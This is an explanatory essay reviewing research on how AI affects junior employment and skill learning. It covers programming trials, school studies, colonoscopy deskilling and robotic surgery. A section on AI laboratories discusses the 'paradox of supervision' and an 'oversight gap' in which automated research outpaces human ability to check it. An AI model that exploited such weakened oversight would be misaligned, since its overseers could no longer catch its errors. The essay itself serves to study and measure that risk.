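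Young people whom large firms reject may also be learning elsewhere. ADP's sample contains few businesses with fewer than ten employees, so it could miss graduates who join small new companies. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a theoretical paper, mentions anecdotal reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has yet tracked where these graduates end up or how much they learn there.

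The safest conclusion is that American firms, particularly large ones, employ fewer people in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI than they would have if earlier trends had continued. AI has plausibly contributed to this since about 2024, but nobody has established how much.

### What do juniors still do?

Job adverts give some idea of how the work itself is changing. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match adverts from before and after ChatGPT's release to task descriptions in O\*NET, the database that Gan used. After the release, the tasks most exposed to AI became less common in junior adverts at firms that adopted it, compared with other firms. The gap between the most and least exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points. This result is only marginally significant, but senior adverts showed no similar decline.

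A firm that automates routine work could give its juniors harder work sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether tasks that used to appear mainly in senior job adverts had begun to appear in junior ones, and found no measurable shift. On this evidence, junior jobs are losing some of their old tasks without gaining senior ones.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates two ways the exposure of junior job adverts to AI can change. Employers can advertise a different mix of jobs or put different tasks into the same job. Changes in the mix account for about 60% of the movement since the third quarter of 2023. The rest comes from redesigned jobs and from the two changes happening together. Counting a firm's junior employees would therefore miss a substantial part of the change in junior work.

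Job adverts record what employers ask for, which may not be what new recruits do. The best figures on actual work come from programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of the company's new code, and a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools every day. As mentioned earlier, AI generates an even higher share of new code at Anthropic. These figures don't separate beginners from veterans, but they suggest that a new programmer at either company will write much less code by hand than one who joined five years ago did, unless someone arranges otherwise.

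For law and research, the evidence is more about what AI can do than how much of the work it has taken over. SIEPR's review describes an experiment in which an AI tool helped young lawyers work faster on tasks such as drafting contracts. These lawyers were still drafting, so they may still learn where contracts go wrong. The review also says AI can now largely do the routine research, analysis and writing common in junior roles, though it doesn't measure how much of this work employers have handed over. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote a recruitment executive who says marketing agencies "have all but stopped requesting entry-level staff", but this is one person's impression of one industry. The evidence doesn't show that AI has taken over as much of literature searching or contract drafting as it has of programming.

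Many Claude users think AI could do a large share of their work. When Anthropic asked about 9,700 of them what share of their work tasks AI could handle, about a third said between 30% and 60%, and nearly a fifth gave a higher figure, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Claude users are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than most workers, and their estimates don't show whether they have stopped doing those tasks themselves.

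Somebody still has to check AI's output, which creates new work. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard's examples include reviewing the quality of AI's output and checking that it complies with rules. Beginners could learn from that work if they get to do it and a more experienced colleague corrects their mistakes. They may not get that correction, since most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey found review less like mentoring than before.

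### Inside the AI laboratories

Staff at companies that build AI use it more heavily than almost anyone, and they are among the people who would have to oversee it. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents said in August 2025 that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Employees tended to hand over tasks that were dull or easy to check and keep design decisions for themselves.

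That boundary was already moving. Between February and August 2025, designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10% of staff's recorded use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent's longest run of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average. Today's models are far more capable, so the survey probably understates how much staff delegate now.

The most common daily uses of Claude were finding and fixing errors in code (55% of respondents) and explaining existing code (42%). Programmers learn a lot from doing both themselves. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug alone reads a lot of unrelated code, and one interviewee said that all this time "you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the bug, so the engineer doesn't read that other code and misses whatever they would have learned from it.

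Junior staff also ask their colleagues less. One employee sent 80 to 90% of questions to Claude. A senior engineer said it was sad that juniors came by less often, but added that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. If the senior engineer is right, AI is taking over some of the teaching as well as the work, which could help or harm beginners overall.

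Several engineers connected fading skills with oversight. Anthropic calls this modern version of Bainbridge's problem the "paradox of supervision". One person worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a very talented junior might propose, and that it took experience to see the danger.

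One senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, because they had learned software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced. Others were relaxed. One admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed, and another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was. A few deliberately did some tasks without Claude to stay sharp.

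These are opinions from people who knew their employer could identify them, and those with strong views were more likely to volunteer. The survey shows that experienced staff at a leading laboratory take the problem seriously enough that some have changed how they work. Anthropic did not test anyone's skills, so the survey can't show whether their judgement has got worse.

Chan and colleagues set out how automated AI research could affect oversight more generally. They define an "oversight gap":

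oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation could reduce people's ability to oversee research while increasing the need for oversight. A laboratory that needs fewer researchers has fewer people available to check the work. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors in the code, because they no longer work on it directly. AI might also produce results that rest on unfamiliar mathematics, or produce them so fast that people check carelessly. Meanwhile, there are more experiments and more code to review, and each decision may matter more if it leads to a bigger jump in capability.

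Automation could also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to supervise, though Chan and colleagues point out that they might spend it making models more capable instead. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better automated checkers might catch errors more cheaply than people do. The paper compares this with the arrival of higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software without controlling every operation of the machine. Some Anthropic engineers made the same comparison, and one added that most programmers had lost a deep understanding of computer memory in the process.

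All of these are possibilities, and the paper's purpose is to get laboratories to measure which ones are happening. It proposes 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how often a later check finds errors that review missed. Chan and colleagues rate the last as the most laborious of the oversight measures, but it comes closest to showing whether review works. Headcount is much easier to collect, but a laboratory could keep its headcount steady for years while hiring only experienced people. To reveal a shortage of future overseers, laboratories would also have to report how many of their researchers are beginners and how much of the work those beginners do themselves.

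## Do beginners learn less when AI does the task?

Beginners who still get junior work often do it with AI. To find out whether they learn less that way, researchers give people the same task, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and then test everyone's unaided performance, which is how well they do without AI. Researchers choose at random because people who choose to use AI may already be less interested in learning.

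### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python code library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and fetching records while handling any that were missing. Half of the programmers had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, with 14 questions on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

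The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). A gap that size would put the average AI user below roughly three quarters of the people who worked without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance in about one in a hundred trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since all 26 AI users completed both jobs, while four people without AI ran out of time.

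The paper reports a 17% difference in scores, meaning percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. The 17% may come from the averages of 50% and 67% in a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. A chart described in the same summary puts the higher average at about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point difference better. In relative terms, the AI group earned about a quarter fewer points than the other group.

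The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors while working, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Many were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result. The quiz tested this kind of knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it by varying the number of errors. The gap in finding errors is bad for oversight because a reviewer of AI-written code must be able to work out why something fails.

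Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
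| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Weighted by size, the first three groups in the table averaged about 33% and the last three about 69%, slightly better than the people who had no AI. The 86% is the average of only two people, and everyone chose their own way of working. Someone who stops to ask how the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway, so we can't conclude from these scores that AI does no harm as long as people ask it to explain things. Anthropic therefore claims no causal link between the patterns and the scores.

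The recordings count against the common belief that people learn how code works by copying it out. Nine people pasted the AI's code into their program and nine others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores were much the same.

In the trial's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a sterner warning. The researchers had to recruit from a different platform and record participants' screens to get a group that worked without AI.

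### Objections to the Trio trial

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The trial is therefore mostly evidence about experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show anything about beginners. The session took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the coding, so the trial didn't test what either group remembered later.

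In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus argues that the two groups were too different to compare. Participants coded on a website built for job interviews, which didn't seem to offer the usual autocomplete. In the last pilot, people without AI lost time on basic Python syntax, and the researchers had to add hints. On this view, the trial compared people who had tools with people who didn't, under a time limit that put more stress on the second group.

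That would be a serious problem for any conclusion about speed. It matters less for the result on learning, because the group with the worse tools and more stress scored higher. Still, people may have studied Trio more closely than they would have at work because the tools were poor, in which case the trial exaggerates how much learning a programmer with a normal set-up loses by using AI.

jenniferplusplus also points out that the people who kept asking AI to fix their errors took the longest and did worst. Time and errors can't be enough to teach people, then. If Shen and Tamkin are right about errors, what helps must be working out the cause oneself.

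In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts the main finding and thinks it obvious. He objects more to the claim that AI saved no time, because much of that result comes from people who retyped the AI's code. He calculates that AI users were 25% faster when those people are excluded. He also wonders why researchers funded by Anthropic used GPT-4o when better models existed.

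### Coding agents

Shen and Tamkin expected newer tools to reduce learning further, because a coding agent edits the program itself and leaves the user with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program or adapt the examples themselves.

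Agent users worked faster and produced more accurate pages. But they did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what a particular piece was for. People remember code better when they wrote it, as expected, and remembering function names has little to do with judging a program. The most demanding questions were about how the page would behave if someone changed a line, and there was no reliable evidence that agent users did worse on those.

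In a second task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own page with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, with the agent users slightly ahead. Balepur and colleagues think the agent users' better starting code roughly made up for their weaker understanding of it. Among students whose first pages were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot in the first task did better.

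Among students who used agents, those with weak programming knowledge handed in pages as accurate as the stronger students' pages, but they understood less of their own work. Among those who used the chatbot, stronger students built better pages. So a manager who looks only at finished code would have trouble telling which junior staff using agents understand their code.

The trial also gives a first hint about whether reviewing code can replace writing it. Seven agent users who accepted the AI's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while six who let changes through by typing their next request averaged 62%. (Some students did both at different times.) The file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web programming, so their care may not explain their higher scores. Even they scored below the chatbot users' average. Every question was about the students' own pages,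 so the trial didn't test whether writing code makes people better at finding errors in other people's code.

Most students still preferred the agent. They knew they understood less, and some didn't mind. One asked what the point was of "learning all this" when AI could build it.

### School mathematics and two kinds of tutor

The programming trials involved a few dozen adults each. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a guarded version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and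 a third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

Students did much better on the practice work with either chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, put the gain at 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the guarded one. In the exam that followed, which students took without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the guarded chatbot did about as well as those who had practised without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

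Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Their study assigned the chatbots at random, so it is much stronger evidence than the six patterns in the Trio trial that how people use AI affects what they learn. But the guarded tutor's students did more than twice as well in practice and no better in the exam, so a teacher who saw only their practice would have badly overestimated what they had learned.

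The 17% here is a share of the other group's score, so it isn't comparable with the 17% in the Trio trial. It amounts to only 0.19 standard deviations, according to a review of such experiments by the economists Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes. The gap in the Trio trial was almost four times as large by that measure, though a trial with 52 people estimates the size of an effect much less precisely than one with 1,000.

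### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the rest solved 74% and skipped 11%.

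The researchers themselves found a flaw in that experiment. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do fractions. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. The rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

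In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with people who had used AI solving 71% and the others 77%. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and both gaps were clear. The AI group answered 76% correctly against 89% for the others, and skipped 8% against 1%.

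The effect on performance appeared in all three experiments, and the effect on giving up appeared in one of the two sound ones. Both effects might be brief, since people who have just lost a helper may be annoyed for a few minutes. Nobody lost money by skipping a question, either. These adults had also learned fractions long ago, so the experiments are better evidence about effort than about learning a new skill.

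Liu and colleagues also asked the people who had access to the AI in the second experiment how they had used it. The 61% who mostly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had access to the AI, and those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%.

The last figure shows why such comparisons can mislead. People who ignored the AI did 12 points better than people who never had it, though both groups solved fractions unaided. The kind of person who turns down answers probably does better anyway, so the low scores of those who asked the AI for answers may partly reflect the kind of people they were. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but its three easy fractions may not have been enough to reveal differences in ability or determination.

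### People who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and most of those students had unrestricted access to ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations.

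In the second session, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic unaided. Students who had been allowed to use AI earlier wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. The estimated improvement in overall quality was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

AI didn't save these students time, but they used the time differently. They spent about a tenth less of it on writing and a tenth more on reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, and only 31% of those allowed to use AI had it draft text. Students who used it mainly to do the work wrote better essays that day, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who hadn't been allowed to use AI.

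Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of that day's gain. The weakest quarter of students gained almost nothing, so AI may mostly help people who are already good at learning. But the improvement a week later is hard to dismiss, because students worked without AI and very few had looked anything up in between.

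This result is not unusual. Contractor and Reyes compared their findings with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses tended to come from experiments where AI could do the learner's practice, and gains from experiments where it acted as a coach. Many of the coaching tools were built for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when an employer gives a trainee an ordinary chatbot.

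Contractor and Reyes found two other trials that tested people again after a delay, and in both, people who had practised with AI did better. They were ahead at writing cover letters after 24 hours in one trial and at modifying code after a week in the other, by about 0.41 standard deviations each time. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial that Contractor and Reyes did not count, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting losses.

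The best-known favourable evidence from a workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied software that suggested replies to call-centre staff as they dealt with customers. Staff resolved about 15% more issues with the software, and the least experienced gained most. Some of the gain remained when the system went down, which suggests that staff had learned from the replies it offered. Contractor and Reyes count the study among the few that deal directly with learning at work.

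Outages are useful for this purpose because staff don't choose when they happen and are doing their real job at the time, rather than an exercise for a researcher. But if staff handle customers faster, that doesn't show that they can judge the software's advice. Call-centre staff also have an advantage over someone who delegates writing a program to AI, since they decide whether to send each suggestion and then see how the customer responds. That gives them a case to judge and prompt feedback, which Kahneman and Klein thought people need to develop good intuitions.

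Results from other office work are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but could no longer do it after losing access. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

### Thirty months of homework

None of these trials followed anyone for years. The longest record comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combined up to 30 months of school data from the county with a survey of 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18. By June 2025, about 80% of them said they used AI. Users reported when they had started, and the economists compared how each user's marks changed from then on with the marks of students who never started.

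After six months of using AI, students' homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly exams, taken without AI, were 20% lower. Scores on entrance exams also fell, by 18% for college and 24% for high school, but the full effect took about two years to develop. If that is right, an hour-long experiment could miss most of the damage.

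About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and got high marks for it. Strömberg and colleagues infer that AI was doing their homework. These students account for most of the losses. AI users did about as well as non-users in exams if they spent as long on their homework.

This was not an experiment, though, and the method assumes that users' marks would otherwise have kept pace with everyone else's. That would be wrong for a boy who starts using AI to finish his homework quickly because he has lost interest in school, since his marks would have fallen anyway. By the end, only a fifth of the students had never used AI, and they were an unusual group. Students also had to report when they started using AI from memory or from an app's records.

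The size of the effect also gives reason for doubt. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores within a single subject, as in most research. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10. It would be surprising if a homework tool lowered scores by several times as much as a typical programme raises them. Some real loss is still likely, since the Turkish experiment also found one and students who have AI do their homework get less practice. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by mid-2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

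### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by which part of the work AI took over and whether the later test depended on it. In Turkey, the chatbot solved problems for students, who then had to solve problems themselves on the exam. In the Trio trial, AI kept people from running into errors, and they did worst on questions about errors. At Middlebury, AI mostly took over some of the writing, which gave students more time to read about the facts and concepts covered on the tests. The essay results also fit reasonably well, since the students whose improvement vanished were those who had let ChatGPT do the work.

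Results also depend on how students use the time AI saves them. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes and little else to do, so they used the saved time to keep studying the same topic. The Chinese students could stop studying instead. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result is about learning per minute, and that people who use AI to finish sooner may learn less in total even if they learn more per minute.

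Participants also had different reasons to learn. Each correct answer at Middlebury earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. The programmers in the Trio trial got a flat fee of $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could. One programmer wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and reported reading the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have.

A junior employee with a deadline is in much the same position as the programmers. Goedecke points out that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, so an engineer who avoids AI in order to learn is doing the job worse. He suggests that engineers may eventually have to set aside perhaps 20% of their time to study their own code, much as doctors take courses.

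He also makes the best argument that faster work could help beginners. Someone who learns less from each task but completes more of them might learn more overall. The Trio figures allow a rough check. The four people who had AI write everything scored 39%, against about 65% for those without AI. To make up the difference, the four would have needed to do about 1.7 times as many tasks, but they were only about 1.3 times as fast. Today's agents can speed up programming by much more than that, but they also leave the programmer less to do in each task. None of these trials measured whether a junior who approves ten changes in a day learns more than one who writes two.

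## What has happened to the skills of doctors who work with AI and robots?

The trials with programmers and students mostly tested people who were learning something new. Medicine also has evidence on experts who already had a skill before they started using AI. Many of them are worried. In a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

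Most of the evidence on whether they are right comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist, the doctor who does the procedure, guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and then inspects the lining on a screen while slowly drawing the camera back. The doctor is looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. Hospitals judge how well doctors do this by a simple measure:

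adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies the doctor did

Patients whose doctors find growths in a higher share of colonoscopies are less likely to get bowel cancer later. In the last few years, hospitals have added AI that draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a growth.

### Four centres in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after it was introduced. Four Polish endoscopy centres had joined a trial of AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers used unaided procedures from about the three months before the AI arrived and the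 three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for 27.6 years on average.

Before they had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be quite small. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Most of the doctors did worse than before, and four did better.

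When they used the AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is lower than their unaided rate in the autumn, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had lost.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. Those trials found that AI raises the detection rate, by 8.1 points on average in one analysis of 20 trials. If the doctors in them were using AI with some patients and had got worse at working without it, the comparison would make AI look better than it is. A study of American veterans' hospitals avoids this problem because it compared 42 hospitals that received AI with 97 where doctors had no AI to depend on. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, according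 to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. So AI probably helps doctors find more adenomas while they are using it, but the veterans' study did not test how well those doctors performed without it.

### What else changed that winter

The Polish study had no comparison group of centres that never received AI, so anything else that changed between the autumn of 2021 and the following March could have lowered the detection rate. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

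In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. That is possible, but the figures may greatly overstate the growth in the doctors' total workload because they leave out the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing.

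The change in patients is a bigger problem. People who came off a waiting list in January may have had fewer adenomas than those whom doctors saw in October. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not properly for why each patient needed a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review's search found direct evidence of deskilling only in this colonoscopy study.

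The drop was also uneven. The centre with the highest detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, and the next highest from 29.4% to 21.0%. The other two started at about 22% and fell by less than four percentage points each. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the best performers may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. The five female doctors' rate fell by 15 points, while the 14 men's fell by only 2.9, which could easily be chance. It is hard to see why AI would harm women's skills so much more than men's, so perhaps something largely unrelated to AI happened at one or two centres.

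Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept all their old skill and made less use of it. They knew when the AI was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought a change of habits more likely. The doctors were also still practising without AI, in almost half of their colonoscopies in the second period. One way to check for a change of habits would be to see whether they had started drawing the camera back faster, but the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took.

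Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a third possibility, "skill reallocation", in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably looks out for growths, doctors may focus less on spotting them and more on bringing every fold of the bowel into view, or on deciding which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish data are of little use for testing this idea. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are so rare that a study of this size could have missed a substantial fall.

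In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers say that they meant the study to generate a hypothesis and that proper trials must now determine whether the effect is real. That seems right, since the study gives good reason to run trials but is only weak evidence that AI makes experts worse at finding adenomas.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since tested something similar. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, instead of counting adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

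Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found such growths in 28.3% of patients before using the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant. Three of the six did better in the last phase than in the first, and three did worse. But the margin of error is wide enough that their true rate could have dropped to about 23%, a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland.

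Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. If the decline in Poland was real, it may wear off once doctors stop using AI. A temporary decline looks more like a habit than a lost skill, though the Norwegian doctors might also have lost some skill and regained it through practice in the last phase.

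Results from Japan make that explanation less convincing, because doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied one hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. They matched 2,356 patients whose doctors had used AI with 2,356 whose doctors had not. The doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept getting better at detecting them without it, and the rest stayed about the same. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

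*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI. It also says that the drop among Polish doctors was largest in the less experienced ones, which is a mistake because all 19 were experienced.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. They suggest that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that there were only 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and that they averaged 20.6 mm across. Finding something that big hardly depends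 on AI, so the patients probably differed in ways that the matching had missed. The much larger veterans' study supports Okumura, because cancer detection did not differ significantly between hospitals with and without AI.

Of the three studies that have looked for a decline in skill among experienced endoscopists, one found it. None randomly assigned doctors to AI exposure, so the question remains open, but a large and lasting loss of skill now looks less likely than the Polish figures suggested.

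### Surgical residents and the robot

All of those experienced doctors learned colonoscopy before AI could help them. Trainees may never get the chance to become as good. The best-known study of how that can happen is about surgical robots with little or no AI. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years comparing how residents, the doctors training to be surgeons, learned traditional and robotic surgery at five sites. Beane also interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

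In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so a resident learns by helping. The resident begins by holding tissue out of the way, then closes wounds, and gradually takes on harder parts of the operation. The senior surgeon stands across the table and can correct a wrong movement at once.

With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console and can do nearly all of the operation alone, so the resident mostly watches. Handing over the controls slows the operation and gains the surgeon nothing, so the surgeon is tempted to take them back as soon as the resident hesitates. Beane found that the approved way of learning, in which residents take a growing part in real operations, worked well in open surgery but badly in robotic surgery.

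A minority of residents became competent anyway, in ways their hospitals discouraged or did not officially allow. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of the general training they were supposed to get. They rehearsed away from patients, for instance with recordings and simulators, even though their teachers valued practice on real cases. They also operated at the limit of their ability with little supervision, when a senior surgeon was supposed to supervise them closely. Beane called this "shadow learning", and it worked for those residents, but a hospital could hardly recommend it to everyone.

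Surgeons still did the operating, but the robot let them manage without an assistant, and trainees had learned by assisting. An experienced programmer with several AI agents is in a similar position, since she no longer needs a junior to write the simple parts. A trainee can therefore lose her apprenticeship even if the expert's own work has hardly changed. Beane's account also fits the lack of any obvious alarm, because a skilled surgeon was still in charge of the operations.

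Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade told Newsweek, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery, as Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* This is one surgeon's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that every lost skill will be missed. It doesn't answer Beane's concern, though, because most of Beane's residents were not learning the new technique properly, while Chehade's young surgeons were good at it and lacked the old one.

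### Do trainees learn more with AI watching?

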